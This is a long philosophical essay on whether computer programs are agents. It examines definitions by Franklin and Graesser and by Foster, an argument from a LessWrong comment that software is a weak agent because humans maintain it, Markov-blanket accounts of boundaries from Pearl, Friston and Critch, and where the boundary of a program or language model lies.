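# Is a computer program an agent? Boundaries, human maintenance and the fragility of software

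## The argument that software is at best a weak agent

An agent, in the broadest sense, is something that acts. People are the standard example, but researchers in artificial intelligence, philosophy and biology also apply the word to animals, robots, single cells and even countries. They disagree about whether it fits a computer program. One reason to think it does is that a program can take in information, respond to it and change things in the world, sometimes for years without a pause. But people write the program, repair it when it breaks and look after the machines it runs on. Some argue that this dependence makes software a weak agent at best, or no agent at all.

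The question has no obvious answer, mainly because "agent" has no agreed meaning. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected ten definitions then in use among researchers and companies, and the answer depends on which one is used. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser noted that every program meets this definition if taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Jose Brustoloni's definition requires purposeful action "in the real world", which excludes software.

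After thirty years, there is still no agreement on what an agent is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires at least five elements: a standing intent, perception of the situation, appraisal of what matters in it, a constrained choice of action, and feedback that leads to revision. By this standard, a system that only reacts, executes or optimizes is not an agent. One reader commenting on *Agency is not a natural kind*, a post on LessWrong (an internet forum widely read in AI safety), doubted that the different senses of "agent" refer to a single concept, and said that a thing can be an agent in one sense but not in another.

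### Two answers from computer science

Franklin and Graesser base their own definition on what people, most animals, some robots and some software have in common. They propose that an autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. The agenda still counts as the system's own if a designer put it there, as it may have been, but the system must work without anyone to feed it input or interpret its output.

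Franklin and Graesser do not count a payroll program as an agent. It could be said to sense the world through its input and act on the world through its output, but its output does not normally affect what it senses later. It also runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again, so it does not act over time. A thermostat does qualify, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. A bacterium also qualifies. Franklin and Graesser accept the thermostat as the kind of odd case that occurs at the edge of any definition.

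They apply the same test to other programs. A spell checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent, but one that watched a person type and corrected mistakes immediately might well be. Sumpy, a program that wanders through a computer's file system, compresses and backs up files, and sleeps when the machine is busy, is an agent. Whether something is an agent also depends on its surroundings, since a robot with only visual sensors stops being one in the dark.

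A more recent answer relies on three terms from computing. A *process* is a program while it runs, with the memory and permissions that the operating system gives it. The program is like a recipe, and the process is like a cook following it. The *operating system* is the software that shares one machine among many processes and keeps them apart. On a phone, it lets music play while a map is open, and it stops the map from reading the banking app's memory. A *programming interface*, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another. A programmer can use these requests without knowing how the software that handles them works.

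Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, a paper of October 2026, puts the distinction in one line: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Agency, on this account, is persistent, goal-directed computation that works out its courses of action while it runs, with limited resources and in an environment that nobody has fully specified in advance. Foster breaks an agent down into four components:

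- a goal, which may be incomplete and may change;
- a policy generator, which decides what to do from the goal, the observations, the memory and the capabilities at hand;
- a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next and influences later behavior;
- an interface to the environment, meaning the actions open to the agent and the observations it can receive.

In Foster's account, whether a system is an agent depends mostly on its policy generator. Foster's test case is the Kubernetes operator, a program that monitors a cluster of computers and applies a known sequence of corrections whenever the cluster departs from its desired state. The operator runs for a long time and acts without prompting, but it is not an agent because a developer fixed its policy before it started. A language model on its own is not an agent either, because it has no memory and pursues no goal from one exchange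 to the next. A system that keeps its context across conversations, chooses its own actions toward a user's objective and adapts to feedback is an agent. Foster treats the difference as a continuum from fixed procedures to open-ended generation of plans, and offers the four components as a conceptual breakdown rather than a formal model.

The two definitions disagree about a good deal of software. A Kubernetes operator senses, acts, keeps running and changes what it will observe next, so it seems to pass Franklin and Graesser's test for the same reasons as the thermostat, but Foster excludes it. Both definitions concern what a system does while it is working, and neither considers who maintains it. Franklin and Graesser require that nobody feed the agent its input, but they don't mention repairs. Foster's persistence means keeping state and experience over long periods. An agent could therefore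 meet either definition while relying on engineers who are on call day and night.

### The boundary answer

The LessWrong user edbs focused on maintenance in a 2024 comment on *Decomposing Agency*, an essay published that July by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas about how the parts of an agent, such as its goals and its capacity to plan, could sit in separate systems. edbs approached the subject from active inference, a theory from neuroscience. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets*, another LessWrong post, explains the theory with the example of thirst. Agents have strong expectations about what they will observe, and these expectations favor their survival. People expect to have enough water in their bodies, and they keep that expectation true by drinking regularly. Drawing on this theory, edbs claimed that an agent is first and foremost a boundary that persists.

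The claim rests on three ideas from probability. The first is *conditional independence*. Two facts are conditionally independent, given a third, when someone who knows the third learns nothing about one from the other. Suppose two colleagues take the same train to work and nothing else ever delays them both. If one is late, the other probably is too. But someone who already knows how late the train ran learns nothing more about one colleague's arrival from the other's.

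*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a friend watches a fair coin land and truthfully reports the result, you learn from the report which of two equally likely outcomes occurred, so the report and the coin share one bit. If the friend guesses without looking, the guess and the coin share no information. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if they have no mutual information once the third is known.

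A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. For example, a clerk might work in a windowless room where a telephone is the only link to the outside world. A storm may well affect the clerk's notes, but only through the calls. Anyone with a complete record of both sides of the calls would learn nothing more about the notes by looking at the sky. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a living cell in these terms and divides the blanket into sensory states and active states, which correspond here to what the clerk hears and says.

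edbs then considers four cases. A cubic meter of rock has a lasting boundary but no interior in the informational sense, because whatever disturbs the surface, such as a vibration, passes straight into the middle. In a reply further down, edbs describes the rock as all blanket. Removing a layer exposes only more rock, whereas an organism that loses its surface usually dies. Another reader disputed the rock example, and they disagree about what an interior is. A cubic meter of air has plenty of internal states but no lasting boundary, because it disperses into its surroundings at once. A living organism has both a lasting boundary and an interior, and is therefore an agent.

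Computer programs are the fourth case, and edbs calls them a "middle ground". A program has a boundary made of programming interfaces. edbs gives the example of POSIX, a standard set of interfaces that many operating systems offer to programs. Given what passes through those interfaces, the program's interior is independent of the world outside. In this respect the program resembles the organism, but its boundary lasts mostly because people do a lot of work to protect it. edbs therefore concludes that programs are "not very good agents" and "tend to break a lot".

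The four cases rest on an argument about what it takes to last. The environment varies, and an agent can survive in only some of the states it might be in, so it has to observe its surroundings and steer toward the ones where it can survive. The surroundings also keep changing, so an agent that started with a perfect model of them and never updated it would eventually steer wrongly and die. A rock can last without observing or steering because it is hard, but its hardness also leaves it unable to act.

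edbs acknowledges that this argument is heuristic and is comfortable relying on it without a formal proof. One reader responded with the example of a bacterial species that lives in a completely uniform environment. Such a species would probably evolve to lose its machinery for observing the outside, but its members would still regulate themselves and reproduce. This is a good example, and it limits the argument to environments that change. The argument still largely applies to software, which runs on machines and networks that people keep altering.

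### The argument in numbered premises

The comment is informal, and some of its steps are implicit. As numbered premises, the argument runs like this:

1. An agent is a part of the world that has an interior and a boundary that persists over time.
2. A running program has an interior, because the outside affects its internal states only through its programming interfaces, and these make up its boundary.
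3. That boundary persists over time.
4. Therefore a running program is an agent.
5. The better a thing's boundary persists without help, when the environment disturbs it, the better an agent the thing is.
6. A program's boundary persists mostly because people work to protect it.
7. Therefore a program is not a very good agent.

The reasoning is sound enough if one grants the premises, but the premises are of different kinds. The claims that an agent is a persistent boundary with an interior, and that something is a better agent if it persists without help, are proposals about how to use the word "agent". Someone who prefers Foster's definition can reject both without getting any fact about computers wrong. Whether the outside reaches a program only through its interfaces is a technical question, and the claim that people do most of the protecting is an empirical one, for which edbs gives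 no figures.

*Agentic Software* (2026) describes software in much the same way as edbs. It defines a traditional software system as computing resources, a set of decision rules in source code, and an environment that executes them. Engineers must write all the rules before the system receives any input. Under that definition, every bug fix and every adaptation to a changing environment requires a person to understand the change, find the right place in the code, alter it without breaking anything else, and check the result. This supports edbs only in part, because the need for a human follows from the paper's definition of traditional software. The definition does not show how often programs need such attention or how long they would last without it.

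edbs also makes a bolder claim, that the definition supplies a mathematical test of agenthood. The test concerns flows of mutual information between interior and exterior, and edbs thinks these are quite easy to measure for a computer program. Such a measurement could show how well a boundary separates the two sides. It would not by itself show who keeps the boundary in place. Imagine two copies of the same program on a quiet afternoon, one with an engineer standing by and the other abandoned. The flows of information would be the same in both until something broke. To learn how far a program persists without help, one has to watch what happens when the help is absent, and that takes a different kind of evidence.

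### Two conclusions in one thread

Elsewhere in the same thread, a reader pointed out that an agent could persist for reasons quite unlike those of living things, and that artificial systems might well do so. edbs agreed, and added that systems which depend on humans to build, maintain and support them are "not really agents at all" and are better thought of as powerful tools.

The two conclusions conflict, because a poor agent is still an agent. They differ on the role of self-maintenance, meaning maintenance that a system performs through its own activity. In the original comment, self-maintenance is a matter of degree, so a thing is agent-like to the extent that it persists without help. In the later reply, it is a requirement, so a thing that relies on people to keep its boundary intact is not an agent, however well the boundary holds. The stricter conclusion therefore needs an extra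 premise, that an agent must maintain itself. Some theories of life and mind hold this, but the thread contains no separate argument for it. The arguments edbs gives better support the milder conclusion, that software is a poor agent.

edbs accepts that machine-learning tools can be extremely powerful and dangerous without being independent agents. edbs would count AI systems as agents in the full sense if they could improve themselves with no human help, because any such system would have a boundary that needed maintaining.

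Both verdicts also assume that we know what the word "program" refers to. *Dalek* (2026) raises this difficulty for current AI agents, which typically consist of a model and other components around it. The paper argues that we cannot decide whether such an agent "manages and modifies itself" without first drawing a boundary that settles whether the things it modifies are part of it. Usually, the model modifies objects around it, while maintenance stays external.

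Ordinary software has the same problem. Suppose an online shop crashes and a monitoring script restarts it a minute later. Whether the program recovered by itself or needed outside help depends on whether the script counts as part of it. If the company's engineers count as part of it too, then nearly every repair they make is self-maintenance.

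## What a boundary and an interior are

Whether the monitoring script belongs to the online shop's program depends on where the program ends. In edbs, a thing ends at its Markov blanket, but researchers use that term for two ideas, one of which involves much stronger claims than the other.

### Pearl's definition

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, as *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) recounts. He applied it to Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Each variable is a dot, and arrows run from it to the variables that depend on it directly. In such a diagram, a variable's blanket is the smallest set of other variables that separates it from all the rest. More generally, a set of variables B separates X from Y if this equation holds for every value of B:

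p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) × p(y | b)

The bar means "given". This is conditional independence in symbols, and it is equivalent to I(X; Y | B) = 0, where I is mutual information.

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a rule for finding a variable's blanket in such a diagram. The blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. An example shows why the last group is needed. Suppose a car won't start, and the only possible reasons are a flat battery and an empty tank. The battery and the fuel level are normally unrelated, but a driver who knows that the engine won't start, and then finds the tank full, can conclude that the battery is flat. The fuel level therefore has to be in the battery's blanket. Statisticians call the engine a *collider* here because two arrows run into it, and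 knowing the state of a collider connects its causes instead of separating them.

Pearl's definition does not involve space, matter or life, so anyone who uses a blanket as the edge of a physical thing has to add an interpretation. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) treats a cup's surface as its blanket, because all influence between the inside and the outside must pass through the wall, the rim or the handle. The paper treats the blanket of the person drinking from the cup as a different kind of boundary.

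### Friston's four kinds of states

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, made the blanket part of the *free energy principle*, the theory behind active inference. He divides the states of the world into four kinds:

- internal states, which are inside the system;
- external states, which are outside it;
- sensory states, the part of the blanket that internal states do not influence directly;
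- active states, the part of the blanket that external states do not influence directly.

Internal and external states never influence each other directly. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) illustrates the scheme with a bacterium. The cell's contents are the internal states, the membrane supplies the sensory states, and protein filaments under the membrane supply the active states.

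The principle's central claim is that anything with such a blanket behaves as if it infers what is going on around it, once it has reached a steady state. Here, a system is in a steady state when its condition keeps changing but the odds of finding it in any particular condition stay the same.

A system in a steady state spends most of its time in its more probable conditions. Friston measures how improbable a condition is by its *surprisal*, −ln p(x), which grows as the probability shrinks. One part of the system's motion reduces surprisal, which counteracts the random disturbances that would otherwise scatter the system. The rest carries the system among equally probable conditions. If there is a blanket, and if certain kinds of circulation across it are absent, one can describe how the internal and active states move without mentioning the external states.

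The next step is to pair the inside with the outside. Each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and a range of possible external states, each with its own probability. Suppose one state of a cell's membrane usually occurs with plenty of sugar outside and plenty of some enzyme inside, and another with little of either. The enzyme level then corresponds to a set of probabilities about the sugar. When the level changes, the cell behaves as if it were updating a belief about its surroundings, although it need not think. In this theory, *free energy* is an upper limit on surprisal, and the as-if inference consists of reducing it.

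A blanket alone does not justify this conclusion. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) lists three requirements from Friston's later work: the system must have a steady state, the blanket must hold in that steady state, and a smooth mapping must connect the average internal states with the average external ones. These requirements matter for edbs's argument, which moved quickly from persistence behind a blanket to a need to observe and learn. One reader in the thread had looked for the mathematics behind that step and traced the citations to one section of one Friston paper, where the example did not obviously generalize.

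### Critch's definition

The AI researcher Andrew Critch divides the world in much the same way, but does without the claim about inference. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a LessWrong post of 2022, he defines a living system by four conditions:

- (a) It is a part of the world.
- (b) It has a subsystem, the *boundary*, that approximately separates another subsystem, the *viscera*, from the rest of the world in terms of cause and effect.
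- (c) The boundary divides into active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct it inward.
- (d) The boundary and the viscera together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four conditions.

Critch avoids the word "agent" here because he thinks that living systems are often not very agentic.

To make the conditions precise, he treats the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. The world state W includes every detail of the world at one moment. He splits it into the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E, which together cover all of W without overlapping. These need not be separate regions of space. For the clerk in the windowless room, V would be the clerk and the notes, P what comes out of the earpiece, A what goes into the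 mouthpiece, and E everything else.

Since real boundaries leak, Critch measures how much. If a prime marks the next time step, the two measures are:

Infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

"Agg" stands for any way of combining the values over time, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration is the information the present environment gives about the system's next viscera and actions, beyond what the system's whole present state, including its perceptions, already gives. Exfiltration is the information the present viscera give about the next perceptions and environment, beyond what everything else in the present already gives. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

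Suppose that each minute is equally likely to be rainy or dry outside the clerk's room, whatever the weather was before, and that nobody mentions the weather on the telephone. If the clerk writes down only what callers say, infiltration is zero. If the walls are so thin that the clerk always hears the weather and writes it down, infiltration is one bit per minute. If the clerk can make out the weather in only one minute out of ten, and writes about it only then, infiltration is a tenth of a bit per minute. The telephone calls never count as infiltration, however much the clerk learns from them.

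Condition (d) requires a definition of a decision. Critch defines a *decision rule* as any function that takes the present V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. The rule ignores the environment, E, so it treats the system as if E could affect it only through its perceptions. One can measure the rule's error, for example by how much the system's real behavior would surprise someone who relied on the rule. If the error is zero at every moment, infiltration must be zero too, because a rule that ignores E could not predict perfectly if E also affected the system in some other way.

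If a rule keeps fitting a system for some time, then the boundary has therefore stayed fairly intact and the system's own actions have not ruined the rule's later accuracy. An animal that walks off a cliff, for example, soon stops behaving according to the rule that described it. This is what Critch means by decisions perpetuating the arrangement. This account also allows boundaries to open. When two paramecia exchange DNA, information crosses both boundaries, but Critch does not count this as a violation if each cell opens according to its own decision rule.

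Critch finds the overlap with Friston encouraging, but he builds on Pearl's causal diagrams because he finds Friston unclear about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action. He also rejects the assumption that organisms minimize free energy. In his view, many organisms settle for what is good enough, and they can bargain with each other to save energy, then use it for their own goals. He thinks they exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, rather than because they minimize surprise.

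Scott Garrabrant, who has his own formal theory of agents and environments, agreed with most of the post but doubted condition (c). He expected some parts of a boundary to be controlled by both sides or by neither. In a handshake, for instance, the position of each hand depends on both people. Critch replied that one could calculate each side's share of control over each feature and assign the feature accordingly. Garrabrant accepted that this would produce a division, but was not convinced that "active" and "passive" would then be natural categories.

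### Blankets in a model and blankets in the world

A weather forecaster's model might treat tomorrow's rain as independent of last week's, given today's measurements. Today's measurements are then a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense, but they are not a physical boundary in the atmosphere. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that writers on the free energy principle often miss this difference. Blankets like the forecaster's, which they call *Pearl blankets*, are features of a model, and scientists use them as tools. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* takes this stronger reading when it treats the blanket as a statistical measure of how far an organism's self extends.

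According to Bruineberg and colleagues, this creates a dilemma for people who want to use blankets to settle where organisms or minds end. They can keep to Pearl's mathematics, which is sound but does not settle such questions. Or they can add assumptions about what blankets are in the physical world, but then their answers depend mostly on those assumptions.

Some theorists accept the point but still use blankets. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, uses them to redescribe systems that are agents for other reasons: how they are organized and how they measure and control their surroundings. It explicitly does not claim that every system with a blanket is alive or an agent.

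The dilemma applies to edbs too. Measurements of mutual information can show that some division of the world into inside and outside screens one side from the other, but they don't independently support edbs's definition of an agent.

### Things that move

In November 2023 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski posted an argument on LessWrong that he credited to Sam Eisenstat. It concerns models of the world at the level of physics, whose variables describe what is at each place at each time. A blanket in such a model is a fixed set of these variables. But where a cat will be in an hour depends on what it sees and hears in the meantime, so no fixed set of places and times always contains the cat and nothing else. A blanket drawn along the cat's route to the kitchen would enclose an empty corridor if the cat went into the garden. A model could include a special variable for the cat's skin,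 wherever the cat is, but whoever built it would already have found the cat, so the blanket would not help to find it.

John Wentworth, who also researches blankets, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that makes the inside independent of the outside, not only a set of dots in the original diagram. The quantity can be calculated from many places at once, such as the temperature of the skin wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and added an exception for such non-causal blankets to the title of his post.

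He also pointed out that a quantity calculated in this way has no place of its own in the diagram of causes, so it is hard to say which influences enter through it and which leave. Critch needs this information to tell A from P. Wentworth's reply therefore preserves the blanket as a statistical idea, but condition (c) still lacks a causal foundation for anything that moves. Wentworth granted that the simplest version of the blanket idea does not explain where the agent is.

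A related difficulty is identifying the same object over time. The Game of Life is a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, notes that most methods pick out the objects in such a world one moment at a time, and then have to match the objects at one moment with those at the next. This usually works, but it fails when two gliders collide and a single pattern emerges. Biehl finds the same problem in Friston's 2013 account of the blanket. He proposes looking instead for patterns that extend through time as well as space, and in which every part makes every other part more probable. He adds that soap bubbles also have this property, so it cannot be enough for agency.

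Flames and organisms are standard counterexamples to treating boundaries as Markov blankets, because their boundaries move and matter passes through them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many such criticisms to the literature's earlier focus on static blankets, and proposes blankets that can move.

### How often real systems have blankets

Friston argued in 2013 that blankets arise wherever things influence only what is near them. If so, almost everything would have one. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that publications on the principle had defined a blanket in two ways that are not equivalent. Under the first, the outside does not act directly on internal or active states, and the inside does not act directly on external or sensory states. Under the second,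 internal and external states are statistically independent, given the present state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy only the first definition and others that satisfy only the second.

The clerk's room shows that the inside and the outside can influence each other directly only through the boundary and still be statistically dependent given the boundary's present state. This can happen because both may carry traces of an event that the boundary no longer shows. An earlier call about the storm has left traces in the notes, and the storm is still going on. Someone who hears only the present second of the conversation, and has no record of the earlier calls, might therefore learn a lot about the notes by looking at the sky.

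Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the original version of the result connecting blankets with inference. Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none refutes the principle, which applies only where both definitions hold. They conceded that early accounts had not made this explicit. Biehl and colleagues did not claim to have ruled out the principle's general ideas.

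Given this reply, it matters how often both definitions hold. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined the simplest relevant systems, in which every influence is weak and proportional to its cause. If we keep only the strongest effects, the statistical condition holds. In the next approximation, some dependence remains between inside and outside. Its size depends on two products: the strength of the sensory states' effect on the outside times the strength of their effect on the inside, and the same product for the active states. The dependence disappears only if these terms happen to cancel or if certain connections are missing.

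The inference argument also requires that there be no circulation between the different kinds of states. In these systems, that means the states must influence each other equally strongly. Aguilera and colleagues consider this highly unusual for living things, which act on their surroundings in one way and respond to them in another. They also object that the principle describes average tendencies, which can differ greatly from what a particular system does. They compare it to the statement that a population's behavior maximizes fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal will do.

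To answer critics who say that some interesting systems have no blanket, *One person's modus ponens* (2022) relies on work about "soft" blankets, which need not seal off the inside completely, and on an index of how far a system is from having a perfect blanket. In that work, the probability of finding a soft blanket approaches 1 as systems become more complex. This may help the free energy principle, but it doesn't help edbs, because if nearly every complex system has a soft blanket, having one is poor evidence of being an agent.

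Pearson tested the idea on a simulation of two chemicals that spread and react. Under some conditions the chemicals form spots that grow, divide, compete for material and die. For each spot, Pearson compared the concentration of one chemical in the core with its concentration in a ring just outside, and treated the flow of both chemicals across the edge as the blanket. In about 96,000 observations from one long run, the core and the ring shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is somewhat larger than a bit). With the flow held fixed, this rose to 0.130 nats, about 73% higher, instead of falling to zero.

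Pearson explains that the flow is a collider, like the engine that won't start. It depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so someone who knows the flow can work out more about one side from the other. Using the concentrations at the edge as the blanket lowered the dependence by only about a fifth. A band of the surrounding fluid about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the spot from what lay beyond, as it would in any system where influence is short-range. Pearson does not count this as evidence of inference. The averages for core and ring are crude summaries, so the test can't rule out that some other division of the simulation has a proper blanket. But it does show that an edge that looks like an organism's boundary may not work as one statistically.

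These results are less of a problem for Critch than for Friston. Infiltration and exfiltration measure direct influence from one step to the next, so traces of past events do not count against the boundary as long as they came in through P. Critch's measures have a different weakness, which a LessWrong reader explained with a glider in Lenia, a simulated world similar to the Game of Life. Both measures depend on which possible histories of the world one includes and the probability one assigns to each. If the glider only drifts through empty space, many arbitrary ways of dividing up that world will show little leakage. Histories in which bullets fly at the glider give a better test, but one has to choose how many bullets to include. The reader suggested starting instead from the mechanisms that exist in the world and finding boundaries by intervening on them.

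### The rock, the black hole, the bacterium and the environment

The reader who disputed edbs's rock example argued that one can draw a blanket at the rock's surface, and that the inside is then independent of the outside given that blanket. edbs answered that the atoms in a rock are rigidly connected, so when someone presses on it, the whole rock moves and presses back. On this view, an agent needs parts that can be in many different states, so it has to be "squishy".

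The objection is correct. A blanket does not have to keep disturbances out, so a vibration can reach the middle of a rock through its surface without violating the blanket. edbs's answer would work for a perfectly rigid rock, where the motion of the surface would determine the motion of the middle and the interior would have no states of its own. But the middle of a real rock can be warm while the surface is cold, and a crack can grow inside without any sign on the outside, so a real rock does have an interior. A definition that requires only a lasting blanket with something inside it therefore counts the rock as an agent.

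Although rocks don't make decisions, condition (d) doesn't exclude them. Critch's formal version accepts any function from V, A and P to the next V and A as a decision rule, and the laws of heat and elasticity provide one for the rock. That rule can stay accurate for millions of years, whatever the rock does. Excluding the rock requires restricting the permitted rules, for example to those that choose actions by their expected results. Critch mentions such a rule as an illustration but leaves the choice open.

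edbs's cubic meter of air has a similar problem. Its boundary disappears at once if the boundary has to follow the molecules. But if one marks out a fixed cubic meter of space instead, a thick enough layer at the edge should separate the air inside from the air outside, as the band did in Pearson's simulation, and it will do so for as long as there is air. The air fails the test only if one has already decided to follow the matter rather than the place.

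The reader who raised the objection about the rock tests definitions of agency on black holes, because several definitions count them as agents. edbs's definition seems to as well. A black hole lasts, its event horizon is a sharp boundary, and its interior is more than a copy of what crosses the horizon. edbs speculated in reply that a black hole might be an agent that acts only internally, in the same sense that the whole universe is one. Condition (c) is more useful here than (d). In classical physics, nothing behind the horizon can affect anything outside, so a black hole's active boundary is empty. If the definition allows an empty active boundary, the black hole raises the same difficulty as the rock, because it endures without having to choose anything.

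The bacterium in a constant environment is a counterexample to a different claim, that whatever persists must observe and learn. It has a membrane, so a bare blanket definition rightly includes it. Friston's as-if inference also becomes trivial here, because if the surroundings never vary, every internal state corresponds to the same belief about them and the cell has nothing to update. Condition (d) handles the example well because it requires decisions that keep the arrangement going but does not require learning. A cell that pumps out salt and patches its membrane on a fixed schedule can satisfy it.

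The hardest case is the environment itself, because the independence a blanket creates between inside and outside is symmetric. edbs accepts this and says that we usually call the smaller half the agent, although the mathematics does not distinguish between the halves. The pond around a bacterium is then also an agent, and the bacterium's active states are the pond's sensory states.

Critch's measures are directional, but they do not remove the symmetry. If one exchanges V with E and A with P, infiltration becomes exfiltration and the definition still applies. As a mirror image of condition (d), Critch defines a *situation rule*, which predicts the next perceptions and environment from the present A, P and E. When this rule keeps fitting, the environment is hospitable enough for the system to have a niche in it. With the labels exchanged, a hospitable pond meets condition (d) as well as the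 bacterium does. Garrabrant thought that the theory did not yet need to treat agent and environment differently, as long as it kept track of the direction in which information flows. The difference matters for edbs's argument that people protect a program's boundary, because neither the blanket nor the formal version of condition (d) measures which side protects the boundary.

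## Where a program's boundary runs and what gets through it

To find out which side protects a program's boundary, we have to look at the machine the program runs on, but first we have to decide what the program is. For the online shop, it could be the text that the engineers wrote, the file stored on a disk, the process now running on one computer, or the whole service that customers reach through the shop's web address. If the shop has a chatbot, the program could also be the language model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the model together with its memory and tools. These things have different boundaries and last in different ways.

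### Text, file, process and service

The source text has no inputs or outputs and changes only when someone edits it, so in Critch's terms its active boundary is empty. It persists as long as a readable copy survives somewhere, even on paper. A stored file is one physical copy. Its boundary is whatever protects the bits on the disk from being changed, mainly the operating system's rules about who may write to the file. It persists as long as the bits stay the same. Both can last a long time in a drawer, but like edbs's rock, they don't observe or steer anything.

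One could also identify the program with what it computes, wherever the computing happens. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* mentions functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice in which an agent treats every part of the world that runs the same function as itself. Two copies of a program on different continents would then share one boundary. Critch thinks this only moves the problem, because one still has to draw lines between possible algorithms to decide which run essentially the same function.

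*Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a LessWrong post about finding agents in unlabeled data, reports a similar result. The method groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak. It counts solar panels in different places as one agent if they respond to sunlight in exactly the same way. It also quickly merges agents that share resources. The shop's servers handle different customers, so they don't behave identically, but the method might still merge them because they share a database.

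A process lasts until it exits, crashes or loses power. When the monitoring script restarts the shop's program, it starts a new process with new memory, and the old process is gone. The service lasts as long as customers keep getting answers, even if the engineers have replaced every process and machine behind the address. Its boundary consists of the network interfaces through which customers reach it, and perhaps a firewall around the machines, which Critch gives as an example of a boundary.

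edbs's argument seems to rely on different candidates at different points. POSIX interfaces surround a process, but engineers seldom try to save a particular process. When one fails they start another, so what they preserve is the service. One can repair the argument by making it about the service throughout, with network interfaces as the boundary. The claim that people do most of the protecting is then a claim about services, and evidence about how long single processes run does not settle it.

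### How matter comes to run a program

John Wentworth describes how source text relates to the physical machine, using a short script that sets x to 12 and prints 5x + 3. The script specifies that 63 should appear on the screen, but not which transistors carry which voltages along the way. The *compiler stack*, as Wentworth calls it, has to make the machine's physical behavior match the specification. It includes the hardware as well as the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor.

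In this account, noise is much of what separates the program from the world. A person looking at the screen can't detect the voltage in one transistor, and the laptop can't detect single air molecules across the room. Only a summary gets through in each direction. The output is the information about the laptop that matters to the rest of the world, and the input is the information about the rest of the world that matters to the laptop. If anything else about the running program becomes visible from outside, the abstraction leaks. Wentworth thinks the division between agent and environment likewise exists only in a model that leaves out the fine detail.

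Critch's W, by contrast, includes every voltage and every molecule. When a program computes heavily, the laptop warms up and its fan spins faster. For Wentworth, this is a small leak of information that distance and noise mostly remove. Critch's measure counts it as exfiltration even if nobody notices it, so a real program's exfiltration is never quite zero.

Wentworth also allows some freedom in where to draw the boundary on the input side. A person's boundary could be at the eye or at the optic nerve, because both carry much the same information about distant things. For the same reason, a program's boundary could be at the keyboard, in the operating system or in its own memory.

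Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, objects to identifying agents with programs. He describes an agent as a developing behavior. To the extent that a program produces this behavior, he argues, the agent is looking for a better program, not just following the current one. If it found a way to act through other programs elsewhere, those programs could be better candidates for being the agent than the original, even if the original had not changed. Another reader suggests that an agent at one instant might still be a program, and that an agent over time might be a sequence of programs, each valuing a future that contains something similar to itself.

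The shop's service is a sequence of programs, one for each release, but its engineers choose every successor and no release has any preference about the next one, so the service doesn't count as an agent under the reader's proposal. But Nesov's objection weakens one of edbs's inferences. If an agent can move from one program to another, the fact that programs "tend to break a lot" doesn't show that agents made of software would break as often.

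### Language models and the software around them

For language models, philosophers have already compared candidates like these, mostly to find out what might have a mind, if anything does. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out four that David Chalmers had proposed:

- the *model*, the abstract function that the architecture and weights define;
- a *physical instance*, a piece of hardware that runs the model for some period;
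- a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware;
- a *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before, even if the company switches models partway through.

The model lasts as long as a copy of the weights does, but it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. A physical instance has an obvious boundary, but that boundary would divide a single conversation and enclose parts of unrelated ones. One step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, while a single graphics processor handles several conversations at once. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

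Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance, along with two views that define the individual partly by its persona. Their main evidence is how much information passes from earlier to later steps inside the model. For every token (a word or part of a word), the model stores vectors that later steps can consult. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's largest, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier tokens. This internal state is rich but unusual, because anyone with the weights and the transcript can recompute it. An operator could delete the stored vectors every night and rebuild them in the morning, so it is mainly the transcript and the weights that have to last.

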